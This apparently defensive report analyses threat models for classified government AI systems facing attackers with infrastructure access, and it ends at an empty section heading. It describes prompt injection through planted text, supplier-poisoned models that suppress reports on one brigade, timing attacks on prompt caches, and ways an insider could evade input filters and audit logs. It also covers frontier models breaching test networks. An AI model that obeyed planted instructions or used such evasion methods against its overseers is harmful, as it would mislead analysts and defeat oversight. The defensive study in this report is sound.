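# Defence and government threat models for AI systems when the adversary has infrastructure access

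## What an adversary with infrastructure access can reach

Governments now run large language models on classified information. Vincent (2026) reported in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* that US defence officials were moving this work off the models of one commercial developer, Anthropic, and had begun to deploy frontier models tuned for military use. Like a commercial chatbot, such a system consists of a trained model, servers that run it, and an application through which people use it, but it may face different attackers. Most security advice for AI deals with attackers who send a model harmful inputs, and assumes that the machines and staff can be trusted. A defence ministry also faces hostile states, which may find it easier to get in through an administrator's password, a cloud operator, a maintenance technician or the company that supplied the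 model.

*Inference* means running a trained model on an input to produce an output. The *model weights* are the trained numbers that make up the model, and anyone who copies them can run the model. A *threat model* is a statement of who may attack a system, what they can reach, and what the defender wants to protect. An *infrastructure-level adversary* is an attacker who controls or has access to the machines, networks, firmware or administration tools on which a model runs. An *insider* is a person with authorised access who misuses it, or who is tricked or forced into doing so.

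### The path of one prompt

When an analyst types a question into an AI assistant, encryption protects the text on the network, but often only as far as a load balancer, a machine that spreads requests over many servers. Apple's *Private Cloud Compute*, the design statement for the company's own AI cloud, warns that such a machine may end up logging thousands of readable requests during a single troubleshooting session.

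The application then adds standing instructions, earlier turns of the conversation and passages from a document store, so the prompt may hold far more secret text than the analyst typed. The model server parses it, wraps it in a template and cuts it into tokens, the word fragments on which the model works. Each of these steps can leave a copy behind. Ibrahim, Ikram and Salama (2026), in *The Illusion of Local Privacy*, planted a random marker in each prompt and then searched for it in popular programs that run models on a personal computer. They recovered prompts from memory after the model had answered. Wiping the memory reduced what was left but did not remove it all, and some desktop applications also wrote prompts to disk unencrypted. The copies came from ordinary request handling, which any model server has to do in some form, although a classified system may well leave fewer of them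 than consumer software. The snooping program in these tests had only the rights of a normal user.

The operating system beneath the model server manages the server's memory and can read it. In a data centre, the operating system usually runs inside a virtual machine. The hypervisor, which divides one physical computer among several virtual machines, can read the memory of each unless special hardware, called a trusted execution environment, prevents it. The prompt then crosses a link to the accelerator chip, usually a GPU, whose memory also holds the model's weights and a cache of intermediate results for every token so far. The answer is generated one token at a time and passes back through the same layers, where it is readable in each, and often into a stored conversation history.

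Model weights can stay encrypted in storage until the server fetches a key, decrypts them and loads them into the accelerator's memory, where they remain for as long as the service runs. An attacker can read them from that memory, or obtain the key and decrypt the stored copy. Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025) gives an example of the second approach. An attacker who takes over the model owner's administrator account at a cloud provider finds the encrypted weights in storage, changes the key service's policy to gain access, and decrypts them without touching the machine that runs the model.

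The *trusted computing base* is every component and person whose failure would break the security of the system. For a prompt's secrecy, it includes the application, the load balancer, the model server, the operating system, the hypervisor, the accelerator with its drivers and firmware, and everyone who can administer any of them. A customer using somebody else's cloud cannot complete this list. *LLM in the Middle* (2025) points out that the model's developer neither knows nor controls who has access to the infrastructure and the data on it.

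### Why the machine needs plaintext

Ordinary encryption cannot protect a model's weights and data during inference, because the chip has to do arithmetic on them. Each layer of the model multiplies a list of numbers derived from the prompt by a large table of weights, and if either is encrypted this way, the product is meaningless. The chip must therefore work on unencrypted inputs and weights, and it produces unencrypted outputs.

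Fully homomorphic encryption is the exception because it lets a server add and multiply encrypted numbers without decrypting them. Multiplying the encryptions of *a* and *b* gives a result that decrypts to approximately *a* × *b*. The client encrypts the prompt, the server computes on it without being able to read it, and only the client can decrypt the answer. However, an encrypted number can go through only a limited number of successive multiplications before the server must refresh it with a computationally heavy step called bootstrapping. A language model also needs exponentials and divisions, which the server must either approximate with long chains of additions and multiplications or compute by converting to a second encryption scheme and back.

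Inference on encrypted data has become much faster but is still far too slow. *TurboFHE* (You, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports running an encrypted prompt of 128 tokens, roughly a hundred words, through Llama-3-8B, a small open model with 8 billion weights. This took 21.6 seconds on eight recent workstation GPUs and 25.3 seconds on eight H100 data-centre GPUs. On a single H100 it took 94.5 seconds, compared with 366 seconds for the open-source system in *An Open-Source End-to-End FHE Implementation for Privacy-Preserving Llama 3 8B Inference* (2026). These times cover only reading the prompt, not generating a reply.

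Generating the answer is slower still. In *Cachemir*, Yu, Soto and colleagues (2026) reported just under 100 seconds per output token for the same model on a GPU. In *ROSETTA*, Yu, Ding and colleagues (2026) rebuilt Cachemir in their own framework and measured about 8 minutes per decoding pass. Their improved method took about 5 minutes, or 2.3 hours on an ordinary processor. The roughly fivefold gap between the two Cachemir figures hardly matters here, because a 300-word summary (around 400 tokens) would take 11 hours even at the speed reported in *Cachemir*, and well over a day with ROSETTA's method. The largest models have hundreds of billions to a few trillion weights.

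Even a fast version would solve only part of the problem. In Cachemir, the operator cannot read the prompts but can still copy the model, because the server holds the weights unencrypted. Both systems also assume that the server carries out the computation as instructed, but a hostile operator might alter it.

### What there is to protect

An attacker can target the model's weights, its prompts and outputs, its correct behaviour, and its availability. The first two are secrets. Correct behaviour means that the model the owner approved is answering, using the documents it was supposed to get, and availability means that it answers at all.

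In *Surveying the Operational Cybersecurity and Supply Chain Threat Landscape*, Smith and Ingram (2025) of Sandia National Laboratories in the US argue that the last two deserve more attention than conventional security assessments give them. An intruder may want to slow an AI system down, overwhelm its users with false alarms or make it slightly less accurate, rather than steal data. They add that for someone who already has access, attacking the AI component directly is often more practical than using the mathematically crafted inputs common in the academic literature.

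Owners rank the four differently. An AI company puts the weights first because they are the product of expensive training and because their theft is permanent. The company cannot recall a stolen copy or force its safeguards onto whoever now runs it. A leaked prompt matters less to the company because it hurts only one customer.

A ministry may worry less about theft of the model's weights than about its prompts and outputs. The prompts show what the ministry knows and what it is trying to find out, and sometimes which source or sensor the information came from. Officers act on the outputs, so misleading outputs could do more harm than a rival copying the model. If the ministry runs an openly published model, the weights are not secret to begin with. But if it has trained the model further on classified documents, a thief may be able to extract some of them from the weights. A stolen copy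 also lets an opponent work out at leisure, with full knowledge of the model's internals, which inputs will fool it.

### The ladder of attackers

In *When Agents Handle Secrets*, Forough, Kogias and Haddadi (2026) rank attackers by privilege: an outsider, a tenant of the same cloud machine, a malicious infrastructure operator, and a compromised AI agent. Their operator controls both the hypervisor and the hardware's physical configuration. The table separates these powers because a ministry would usually give them to different people. It also adds the supplier, and it assumes ordinary servers, whose hardware does not hide memory from the operator.

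| Attacker | Can read | Can change | Can stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remote user | Answers and response times; other users' data if the software leaks it | The text that the model takes in | Service to others, by flooding it with requests |
| Tenant of the same machine | Traces of a neighbour's activity, sometimes leftover memory | Little, short of breaking out of the virtual machine | Some capacity, by hogging shared resources |
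| Administrator, or controller of the hypervisor | Prompts, outputs, weights and keys in memory; logs and storage | Documents, settings, weights, answers | Everything |
| Person with physical access | Disks; with the right equipment, memory and the links between chips | Components and firmware | Any machine within reach |
| Supplier of hardware or model | Whatever the product can send out | The product's behaviour, before delivery | The product, through a hidden fault or withheld updates |

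The remote user is the weakest of these adversaries but can still do damage. Forough and colleagues cite EchoLeak, a 2025 exploit in which a single malicious email caused Microsoft's Copilot assistant to send out sensitive data without the victim clicking on anything. The email used *prompt injection*, meaning it contained text that the model treated as instructions. A user with a legitimate account can do more. Ibrahim and colleagues found that in llama.cpp, a widely used model server, one authenticated client could restore another's saved conversation, and this worked in all 200 trials. They also exploited the common practice of storing a server's work on the opening of a prompt so that it can answer faster when the same opening recurs. By timing the replies, a client can test guesses about what other people have asked. The timings separated stored from unstored openings perfectly, even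 across the open internet.

A tenant who shares the physical machine usually has to infer information from fainter signals, such as contention for the processor's cache or the memory bus. Occasionally, a flaw exposes data directly. LeftoverLocals, for example, let one program read data another had left in a shared GPU, enough to reconstruct a conversation with a language model.

An adversary can reach far more with administrative control. Kubernetes, the standard software for managing fleets of servers, lets its administrator open a command session inside a running workload. *ENCLAVEX* (Schambach, Arnautov and colleagues, 2026) points out that the administrator can do this even in a confidential virtual machine, whose memory the hardware hides from the hypervisor, and enter as its most privileged user. The attacker doesn't have to be an employee. Apple's engineers note that ransomware gangs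 routinely seek administrators' credentials, and that operators can hardly limit emergency shell access while somebody is using it. For this reason, Apple's own servers have no remote shell. Under Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute*, the same rule applies to the machines Apple now uses in Google's cloud.

An intruder with such control can also hide the intrusion. *RealmEye* (2026) describes a rootkit (a program that subverts the operating system from within) that copies out the weights, tampers with results and intercepts the system calls that would reveal it. Schambach and colleagues exclude denial of service from their threat model because anyone who controls the infrastructure can trivially cause it.

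Physical access lets an attacker reach deeper into a server than administrator access does, but only one server at a time, whereas an administrator can reach the whole fleet remotely. Apple's threat model includes a skilled attacker at the server itself, who may extract data while the chip is processing it.

The supplier is hard to place at the top of the ladder, because it may never enter the data centre and, on a network with no outside connection, may never see a prompt. But it can alter the product before anyone inspects it. Smith and Ingram give examples of third parties who used the same channel. In early 2024 researchers found more than 100 malicious models on Hugging Face, the main public repository, in a file format that can run an attacker's code as the model loads. In late 2022 someone published a fake component of PyTorch, a leading AI framework, under the real component's name,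 and it collected user names and system files from the machines that installed it. Poisoned weights are harder to spot than either, since they contain no foreign code. Forough and colleagues observe that a model poisoned in training will pass a hardware check of what is running, because it is the model the owner meant to run.

### One assistant, attacked from each position

An analyst might ask an assistant on a classified network every morning whether a neighbouring army's bridging units have moved towards a border river. The assistant would answer by summarising about forty new intelligence reports.

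The remote attacker has no account and no connection to the network. He works for the neighbouring army and knows that the ministry collects that army's press and radio traffic, so he plants an instruction in it for the model to treat river exercises as routine. If the instruction gets into a report that the model summarises, and the model follows it, the summary will be wrong. A colleague with a valid login but a lower clearance could try the timing trick and learn that somebody has been asking about bridging units.

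Suppose a logistics chatbot shares the server with the assistant, and an attacker has broken into the chatbot because it was less closely guarded. He may be able to recover fragments of text if the GPU leaves any behind. More likely, he can see only how busy the assistant is, though he can still learn something from a burst of activity at three in the morning.

An administrator paid by the neighbouring state can read the question, the forty reports and the answer, and may be able to work out from the reports who or what supplied them. He can also remove the three reports that mention the bridges from the document store before the model sees them. The summary will then omit the bridges but read as fluently as usual. Inspecting the model would not reveal the tampering, because the weights are unchanged. Alternatively, he can shut the service down on the morning of the crossing.

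A technician replacing a failed drive can take months of stored conversations with it. Disk encryption makes them unreadable if the key does not leave with the drive. Reading a running server's memory takes more skill and more time alone with the machine, but it exposes both the current prompts and the model weights.

The supplier needs none of this access, because it could train the model to play down any report that mentions one particular brigade and to behave correctly otherwise. The isolated network would stop the supplier from reading the analyst's questions, but the attack would work without them. Checking the file against the supplier's digital signature would not help either, since the ministry would be running exactly the weights the supplier shipped.

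## The view that the application should be defended first

The remote attacker in the river example had the weakest position but the easiest plan. Planting a sentence in his own army's press takes almost no money or effort, whereas bribing an administrator or corrupting a supplier takes money, time and luck. That difference is the main reason to defend the *application layer* first, meaning the part of a system that users and their data reach directly: prompts, retrieved documents, tools and programming interfaces.

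One good reason to defend the application first is that anyone who can get text into a report, an email or a web page can attack an assistant that reads it, and the attack can work even if the server has no flaw. EchoLeak, the malicious email that made Microsoft's Copilot send out data, required no access to Microsoft's machines. Better hardware would not have helped, because even a sealed and fully verified server processes planted instructions the same way as legitimate ones. An attacker who steals an analyst's password also comes in through the application, with that analyst's rights. If the application limits the analyst to retrieving forty reports a morning and blocks sending anything outside, the same limits apply to the attacker.

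The other half of the argument is that defenders already have controls for infrastructure. Governments have spent decades writing rules for servers, networks and the people who run them, and a ministry with a classified network should be following those rules before it installs a language model. But nobody wrote them with prompt injection in mind. A security team's next hour of work may therefore do more good on the application than on machines that several layers of controls already protect.

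### What the published lists cover

The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP) is a non-profit whose list of common web flaws many companies use as a checklist. It publishes a similar list, the Top 10 for LLM Applications, for software built on language models. Prompt injection comes first in the 2025 edition. The other entries are disclosure of sensitive information, supply chain weaknesses, poisoning of data or models, careless handling of the model's output by other software, giving an assistant more power to act than it needs, leaks of its standing instructions, weaknesses in the document search that feeds it, misinformation, and unbounded consumption. Unbounded consumption means letting users run so much computation that the service slows down or the bill becomes unaffordable.

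Most of the ten entries concern what goes into the application, what comes out of it, or what it may do. Supply chain weaknesses and poisoning can start earlier, before the owner runs the application. *Unveiling the Landscape of LLM Deployment in the Wild* (Hou, Han and colleagues, 2025) identifies supply chain risk, disclosure and unbounded consumption as the entries that deserve most attention from people who run models on their own servers. None of the ten covers a hostile administrator or host machine.

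The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has a more academic taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, last revised in 2025. It sorts attacks by what the attacker wants, can control and knows. The attacker may want to make the system unavailable, make its outputs wrong, extract private information from it, or get a generative model to produce something its owner forbade. *Poisoning* corrupts the model or its training data, and *evasion* alters an input at the time of use to make the model produce a wrong output.

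The taxonomy includes attackers who control the model or its source code. But it catalogues techniques against *learning* systems, and stealing the weights with an ordinary copy command isn't one of them, so the taxonomy barely covers it. Smith and Ingram similarly complain that researchers study crafted inputs, while an intruder who already has access would do something simpler.

### What NIST assumes is already in place

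NIST also keeps a catalogue of security controls, SP 800-53, from which US federal agencies choose. A *baseline* is the minimum set of controls for a system of low, moderate or high impact, and an *overlay* adapts the controls to one kind of system. In January, NIST (2026) issued an annotated outline of an overlay for using and fine-tuning predictive AI, so that reviewers could comment before a full draft. The outline takes the following as given:

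- The organisation has a process for managing risk and a cybersecurity programme, with policies and controls that also cover its other systems.
- The AI system is of moderate impact under FIPS 199, the federal standard for grading the harm that a breach would do.
- The organisation has selected and implemented the whole moderate baseline.
- Where the overlay adds a refinement to a control, the underlying IT system already has the control itself.

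Individual entries rest on further assumptions beyond the baseline. The entry on real-time monitoring requires tools that already analyse all IT-related activity, and the entry on attacks that overload the system requires the organisation's IT services to already provide some protection. NIST regards the baseline assumption as provisional. It asked reviewers to propose alternatives, and it plans to revisit the assumption.

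These assumptions shape the controls. Under "Prevent Exfiltration", the outline addresses attackers who extract the model's algorithms or training data by using the application, whereas an administrator would copy the files directly. It also suggests testing for planted data that makes the model reveal more than it should.

The outline's longer list of proposed controls also covers layers below the application, with encryption of stored data, restrictions on who may change the system, and integrity checks on software and firmware. It has no controls for protecting the audit log, separating duties or screening staff. NIST says that the list is incomplete, and the moderate baseline already contains all three, so the overlay relies on the baseline for controls on administrators.

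The overlay fits a defence ministry poorly. FIPS 199 classes a system as moderate-impact if a breach would do serious harm, and as high-impact if the harm would be severe or catastrophic. An assistant that could hide a river crossing by failing to report it surely belongs in the high category. NIST also did not write the overlay for classified systems. A companion draft, *Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence (Cyber AI Profile)* (Megas, Cuthill and colleagues, 2025), states at the start that NIST's Information Technology Laboratory develops guidelines for federal information other than national-security information.

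The outline's two worked cases are a system that predicts equipment failures from sensor data and one that screens job applicants, not language models. A ministry that applies the outline to a classified assistant therefore relies on assumptions NIST made for other kinds of system. NIST plans a separate volume for generative AI and aims to finish the series in 2027 if it has the resources. In October 2026, after a presidential order had led to a change of name, NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems COSIS* still listed the January outline as the latest draft.

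### The two threat models compared

The table contrasts this way of thinking with one that takes the infrastructure-level adversary seriously. Real organisations mix the two.

| | Application-level threat model | Infrastructure-level threat model |
|---|---|---|
| Who is trusted | Administrators, host machines, the cloud operator and the hardware; usually the model's supplier | As few of these as possible |
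| Where the attacker enters | Prompts, retrieved documents, tools, stolen user logins | Administration consoles, the hypervisor, firmware, the server room, updates |
| What the attacker knows | The model's answers and whatever is public about it | Possibly the weights, the standing instructions, the filter's rules and the thresholds for alerts |
| What is at stake | A user's data, an answer, whatever the assistant's tools can do | Everyone's prompts and outputs, the weights, every answer, the service itself |
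| Which controls apply | Input and output filters, limits on tools and queries, least privilege, logging | Memory that the operator cannot read, divided authority, vetting, logs kept elsewhere, checks on hardware and weights |
| How a breach would be noticed | Odd prompts or outputs, unusual volumes of queries, an alert to the operations team | A record that the attacker cannot alter, a signed report from the hardware, a suspicious colleague; perhaps never |

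NIST's outline cites the taxonomy's finding that an attacker can extract more from a model the more he knows about it. Knowledge also helps him get past a filter. An input filter typically scores each piece of text and blocks anything above a threshold. An outsider has to find a phrasing that gets through by trial and error, and each failed attempt is a chance to be noticed. An administrator can copy the filter to another machine, try a million phrasings there, and send only the one that works. He could also raise the threshold, or exempt one source of documents from filtering and give false alarms as the reason.

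### An audit log in the hands of its administrator

An audit log records who did what and when, so that misuse leaves a trace. NIST proposes that its AI overlay include both event logging and regular review of the records. Suppose the document store behind the analyst's assistant logs every change, and the bribed administrator wants to remove the three reports that mention the bridges. His ordinary duties give him several ways to keep the log from exposing him.

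An adversary with infrastructure access can turn off the logging of deletions during a maintenance window and turn it back on afterwards. He can delete the data directly from the disk, bypassing the document store's delete command and the logging code. He can let the store log the deletion and then edit the entry. Or he can make the log record the wrong person, perhaps by using a colleague's session.

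A wrong record doesn't have to look suspicious. In *InferD*, Hammouchi and Lenzini (2026) describe an accidental case from building a decoy AI server. Their software ran in a container, a common way of packaging a program with everything it needs. The standard network setting for containers replaces every visitor's address with that of an internal gateway. This produces no error message, and the log looks complete but gives the wrong source for every event. Hammouchi and Lenzini had to design their system around this setting. An administrator could choose it on purpose and, if asked, truthfully say that it was standard.

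The obvious remedy is to send the log to a second machine that somebody else runs. SP 800-53 has controls for this, but not all of them are in the moderate baseline, which the overlay assumes. That baseline limits log management to a subset of privileged users and requires organisations to separate conflicting duties. Only the high baseline requires logs to be stored on a physically separate system. The catalogue also has a rule that two people must approve the deletion of audit records, but no baseline includes it.

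A well-run ministry could adopt all of these, and the third of the administrator's methods, editing old entries, would then fail. Cryptography can help too. Let *e*ₙ be the *n*th log entry and H a hash function, which turns any text into a short fingerprint that changes completely if the text does. The log stores with each entry the value

*h*ₙ = H(*h*ₙ₋₁, *e*ₙ),

so each fingerprint depends on all the entries before it. If the administrator alters entry 500, then *h*₅₀₀ changes and so does every later value. He can recompute them all in a moment, so the chain is useful only if somebody outside his control already holds a copy of, say, *h*₆₀₀. With that copy, a checker who recalculates the chain will see that something before entry 600 has changed.

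But the chain protects entries only after the system has written them. It cannot show that an entry was true when written, or that the system recorded every event. The administrator runs the machine that both holds the documents and produces the evidence about them, so his first two methods still work, and the remote log stores a record that shows no deletion.

Logging still catches outsiders and careless insiders. An administrator who acts on impulse, without first changing what the system records, will probably leave a trace. Against an administrator who plans ahead, a control can be no stronger than the separation between the person being monitored and the person who runs the control.

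### How much infrastructure is open to strangers

A defender of the application-first view can accept all this and reply that hostile administrators are rare. That may be true, but an outsider can also gain an administrator's powers, most easily by finding a server that grants them without authentication.

Hou and colleagues counted such servers. For 15 popular programs for running or using language models, they identified the usual network port, the title of the web page and the text in replies. They then searched for these signs in FOFA, a commercial index of internet-connected devices, and refined the searches by checking some results by hand. On 20 April 2025, the index listed 320,102 matching services. Nearly half, 155,423, ran Ollama, a program that lets people run open models on their own machines. More than 40% of the services accepted unencrypted connections.

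The researchers did not probe all of them. They drew a sample for each program, large enough for a margin of error of about five percentage points, and sent requests without logging in. The programs differed enormously:

| Program | Services listed | Sampled | Answered without a login |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ollama | 155,423 | 384 | 309 (80%) |
| Open WebUI | 37,242 | 381 | 2 (0.5%) |
| Jupyter Notebook | 24,531 | 379 | 53 (14%) |
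| vLLM | 6,077 | 362 | 10 (3%) |
| llama.cpp | 4,234 | 353 | 36 (10%) |

Scaling the samples up to the full counts gives roughly 133,000 services that accepted requests from anyone, about 125,000 of them running Ollama. So the problem was more how people set up Ollama, a very popular program, than a general carelessness about AI.

How these servers responded to strangers matters more than how many there were. On Ollama, 57% of the sampled servers responded to requests for text, which is ordinary use of the application. But 75% responded to a request to list their models, 54% to the command for uploading a model elsewhere, and 28% to the command for deleting one. It is unclear how much of each command a given server would have carried out. Still, these are administrator commands, and they are available through the same interface as the chat.

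The total of 320,102 counts listings, not organisations, and 6,206 listings under a sushi business's domain led to only two internet addresses. Jupyter Notebook is a general programming tool, and many installations may have no language model behind them. There is no evidence that any of the servers belonged to a defence ministry, and a properly isolated classified network would never appear in FOFA. But Amazon hosted 88,257 of the services, so they were not all running on hobbyists' home computers.

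The figures matter for defence mainly because of their cause. Hammouchi and Lenzini argue that software for running AI models tends to be designed for a trusted network, leaving isolation to whoever installs it. By default, Ollama accepts connections only from programs on its own machine, but its documented setup for several users opens it to the whole network. Ray, which spreads AI workloads over many computers, deliberately has no login on its control dashboard because its makers expect a firewall to keep strangers out. Attackers exploited Ray's exposed interface in a campaign known as ShadowRay.

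A ministry may well run the same programs behind its own firewall, which keeps outsiders away from them, as their makers expected. But anyone who gets onto the internal network, whether a colleague, a contractor or an intruder with a stolen password, could find the same unprotected interface that Hou and colleagues found on the open internet. NIST's overlay relies on the baseline to control access to the server, while the server's makers rely on a firewall, so if neither assumption quite holds, access is left uncontrolled.

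Attackers also use the AI application as a route to the infrastructure beneath it. Hammouchi and Lenzini's decoy imitated common AI services without running anything that visitors sent. In its first deployment, it received a program built to collect cloud credentials. The attackers tried to abuse a feature of LiteLLM, a gateway that passes requests to different models. The feature tests a connection to an outside tool by starting a program. The attempts came from only three sources, so they are weak evidence of how common such attacks are. But they show how easily an attacker can move from the first column of the comparison to the second, because someone who gets those credentials can log in to the cloud account as its owner.

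### The falling price of a break-in

Most networks have some protection, and gaining control of a well-maintained one used to take skilled people a long time. This was the best argument for treating attackers with infrastructure access as rare, but AI has weakened it considerably in 2026.

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) builds *cyber ranges*, simulated networks that a model tries to break into on its own. In April, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete The Last Ones, a range that simulates a small, weakly defended company network. AISI concluded at the time that the model could attack at least networks of that kind once it had access to them. It also warned that its ranges were easier to attack than real networks, because they had no active defenders and did not penalize a model for actions that would set off alarms.

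AISI then built harder ranges. For the hardest, Zero Energy, the designers modelled likely threats, reviewed the design's security and planted no deliberate way in, according to AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026). Two OpenAI models have now broken into it without human help. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both succeeded in every completed run, while the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol failed every attempt. GPT-6.2 Astra completed all 12 of its runs, and GPT-6 Astra completed 11 before an unrelated fault stopped the twelfth, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026). GPT-6.2 Astra's quickest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50 in computing, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026).

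The models had several advantages. AISI had switched off the safeguards that normally make them refuse such work, no security team was watching, and a setup error gave them more initial access than AISI intended.

The extra starting access makes the result weaker evidence about a stranger on the internet, but it matters less for an insider or someone who has stolen an insider's login, because they already have a foothold. The lack of defenders is a more serious limitation. A good team might well have spotted the intrusion and cut it off, and AISI's test cannot show how often that would happen. But five hours fits within a single night, so the team would need to be awake and have the authority to act. Zero Energy is also a model of a company's network, so the test does not show that the same attack would work on an isolated classified one.

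The safeguards offer the least reassurance, because a state could run a model that has none. *Open-weight* models, which anyone can download, trailed the leading closed models by only about seven months on The Last Ones, according to The Decoder's *Open weight models now match frontier cyber performance*. One full-length attempt cost about $85 with a closed model, Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, about $46 with the Chinese open model GLM-5.2, and $1.19 with another, DeepSeek V4-Pro. These are prices per attempt, not per success, but they are low enough that an attacker can afford to fail often. A hostile state could always pay for a break-in, so the main change is that more attackers other than states can now afford one.

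### Whether good practice is enough

A week before AISI's results, *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster* (2026) gave a calmer account of the attacks using AI agents seen since September by staff at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), which advises organisations on defence and helps them after attacks. NCSC's central judgement, as reported in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026), is that good security practice can stop almost all of these attacks. The agency reported a marked rise in them but no new kinds of weakness. It found the tools fast, cheap and thorough, but also noisy and so easy to detect, though it warned that later ones might be stealthier.

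Earlier evidence also supports this view. Martin (2026) reported in September, in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*, that models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta had reached real systems during security evaluations over the summer. In most cases they got in by basic means such as reusing exposed credentials.

The NCSC's finding and AISI's are compatible because the NCSC's covers attacks people were carrying out in the autumn with widely available tools, while AISI's covers what the best models can do in a test. By 1 December, the NCSC had responded to AISI's result with a second post, *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026). It called the result "a significant step up in cyber capability", according to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026), and told organisations to reduce what they expose to the internet.

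For a ministry, the November judgement is limited by its wording, which covers only what the NCSC *has seen*. An agency mostly sees attacks that somebody detected or reported, and noisy tools are the ones people detect. A patient state intruder with an administrator's password might not appear in such a sample, so the absence of sophisticated attacks from it is weak evidence that they are rare.

It also gives less support to the application-first view than it seems to. The NCSC names weaknesses such as a forgotten key or an unprotected programming interface, which an AI agent can now find in minutes. A prompt filter would not protect against either. They are gaps in the routine security of machines and accounts, which NIST's overlay assumes is already in place. If good practice would have stopped nearly everything, many of the victims lacked it.

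Outsiders who can plant text are the most numerous attackers, as this view holds, and securing the servers will not stop them. But the case for defending the application first depends on the servers already being secure, which each organisation can check rather than assume. AISI checked a staging copy of its own research platform over two weeks, using a range of frontier models. The models helped its teams find several real faults, including a previously unnoticed one in the cloud setup that would have let an attacker impersonate other users.

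## The view that accredited facilities and networks are enough

Before a defence ministry lets a system handle secrets, inspectors usually examine the machines, the building and the network, and a named official signs to accept the remaining risk. This process is called *accreditation*. The established defence approach is to apply it to AI with little change, treating a language model like any other program on a classified network. The model runs inside an approved boundary, only cleared people have access, and the ministry controls what crosses the boundary.

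The approach has real strengths. An *air gap*, the absence of any connection to outside networks, keeps strangers away from unprotected model servers like the many that Hou and colleagues found on the open internet. It also helps against undiscovered flaws, such as a bug that exposes other people's conversations, because an attacker still has to reach the server to exploit them. The ministry also already has the buildings, guards and rules that the approach requires.

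### What the official signs for

In the US, an *authorisation to operate* is a senior official's written decision to accept the risk of running a system. The system's owner grades the harm a breach would do, chooses matching controls from NIST's catalogue, puts them in place and has an assessor test them. The official reads the findings, including the list of unfixed weaknesses, then approves the system, approves it with conditions or refuses it.

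Classified systems follow a stricter version of this procedure than the one behind NIST's AI overlay. Civilian agencies give each system a single grade, based on the most serious type of harm it could cause. Under CNSSI 1253, the instruction for national security systems, each system gets separate grades for secrecy, correctness and availability. An assistant that summarises reports on a border river could therefore have a high grade for correctness but a lower one for availability, if the ministry could manage without it for a day.

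An authorisation usually lasts for up to three years but is based on a judgement about risk at one moment, while the software that serves a language model may change every few weeks. In September 2025 the Pentagon announced a replacement process that relies more on automation and continuous monitoring. Britain's Ministry of Defence had already gone further in 2023, when it began replacing accreditation with an approach called Secure by Design. Its project teams are now responsible for the security risk throughout a system's life and can't hand it to an accreditor at the end. NATO's published security policy still requires accreditation for any system that handles the alliance's classified information.

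### The Impact Levels

A ministry that uses a commercial cloud also has to assess the cloud company. The US Defense Department grades cloud services by the information they may hold, using *Impact Levels* (ILs). Its Cloud Computing Security Requirements Guide has four levels, since levels 1 and 3 were dropped.

| Level | Information | Who may share the hardware | Connection | Cloud staff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
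| IL2 | Public or of low sensitivity | Any customer | Internet | Basic background check |
| IL4 | Controlled but unclassified | Other customers, with strong virtual separation | The department's unclassified network, through a monitored gateway | US persons with a fuller investigation |
| IL5 | More sensitive unclassified, including some national security systems | Federal agencies only | As for IL4 | As for IL4 |
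| IL6 | Up to Secret | Federal agencies only, on hardware separate from unclassified systems | The department's Secret network, SIPRNet | US citizens with a Secret clearance |

The guide's requirements for IL6 start with the controls that civilian agencies require of cloud companies, then add the department's own requirements for IL4 and IL5 and an overlay for classified information. The cloud company must also house the machines in a facility cleared for classified work. Top Secret systems come under the intelligence agencies' rules.

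Separate hardware protects well against an attacker who rents space on the same machine, since a company's chatbot can't share a server with an IL5 system. The impact levels protect much less against the cloud's own administrators. They restrict who can be an administrator, but a cleared administrator of an ordinary server can still read its memory.

Even the rule on who may administer a system can fail in practice. ProPublica reported in July 2025 that Microsoft had used engineers in China to help maintain Defense Department cloud systems holding IL4 and IL5 data. The engineers decided which commands to run, and American "digital escorts" with clearances typed them in. This seemed to satisfy the rules because no foreigner operated the systems directly, but many escorts lacked the skill to tell whether a command was harmful. Microsoft said within days that it had stopped using China-based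 engineers for this work.

### Rooms and stray signals

US agencies handle their most closely held intelligence in rooms built to Intelligence Community Directive 705 (ICD 705), called *sensitive compartmented information facilities* (SCIFs). Sensitive compartmented information is intelligence that a person may see only with special approval on top of a clearance. Servers that hold information classified Secret don't necessarily need to be in a SCIF.

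The technical specifications require bars across any air duct with an opening larger than 96 square inches, which a person might crawl through. Walls and doors have to muffle speech, and visitors leave their phones outside. Guards must respond to an alarm within about 15 minutes if the secrets are in safes, or about 5 if they are out in the open, as they are on a running server. An accrediting official approves the construction plan before work starts, to prevent anyone from hiding a microphone in the wall.

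These measures guard against intruders who want to reach the machine or eavesdrop on its users. They offer little protection against a technician whom the guards let in to replace a failed drive. SCIF rules can require him to sign a log and be escorted, but an escort who doesn't understand the work will have the same difficulty supervising him as Microsoft's escorts had.

TEMPEST is the US government's name for the study and control of stray signals from electronic devices. These devices give off faint radio waves that can reveal what they are processing. In 1985 the Dutch engineer Wim van Eck showed that modest equipment could reconstruct the picture on a computer screen from a distance. Shielding, filters on power cables and distance reduce the danger. Installers also keep cables that carry readable secrets ("red") apart from those that carry only encrypted or unclassified traffic ("black"),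 because signals can leak from one to the other.

Distance helps because a signal spreads out. In open space, a source that radiates power *P* produces at distance *r* a power per unit area of

*S* = *P* / (4π*r*²),

so a listener ten times further away receives a hundredth as much. NATO sorts equipment into three levels that correspond roughly to a listener 1, 20 or 100 metres away. By the formula, the signal at 20 metres is 400 times weaker than at 1 metre, and at 100 metres it is 10,000 times weaker.

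For someone picking up an AI assistant's electromagnetic emissions from a distance, the screen on the analyst's desk is probably a better target than the servers, because thousands of arithmetic operations overlap in the servers at any instant. This doesn't apply to an attacker who can hold a probe against the chip, and TEMPEST zones were not designed to stop that kind of attack.

### What crosses the boundary

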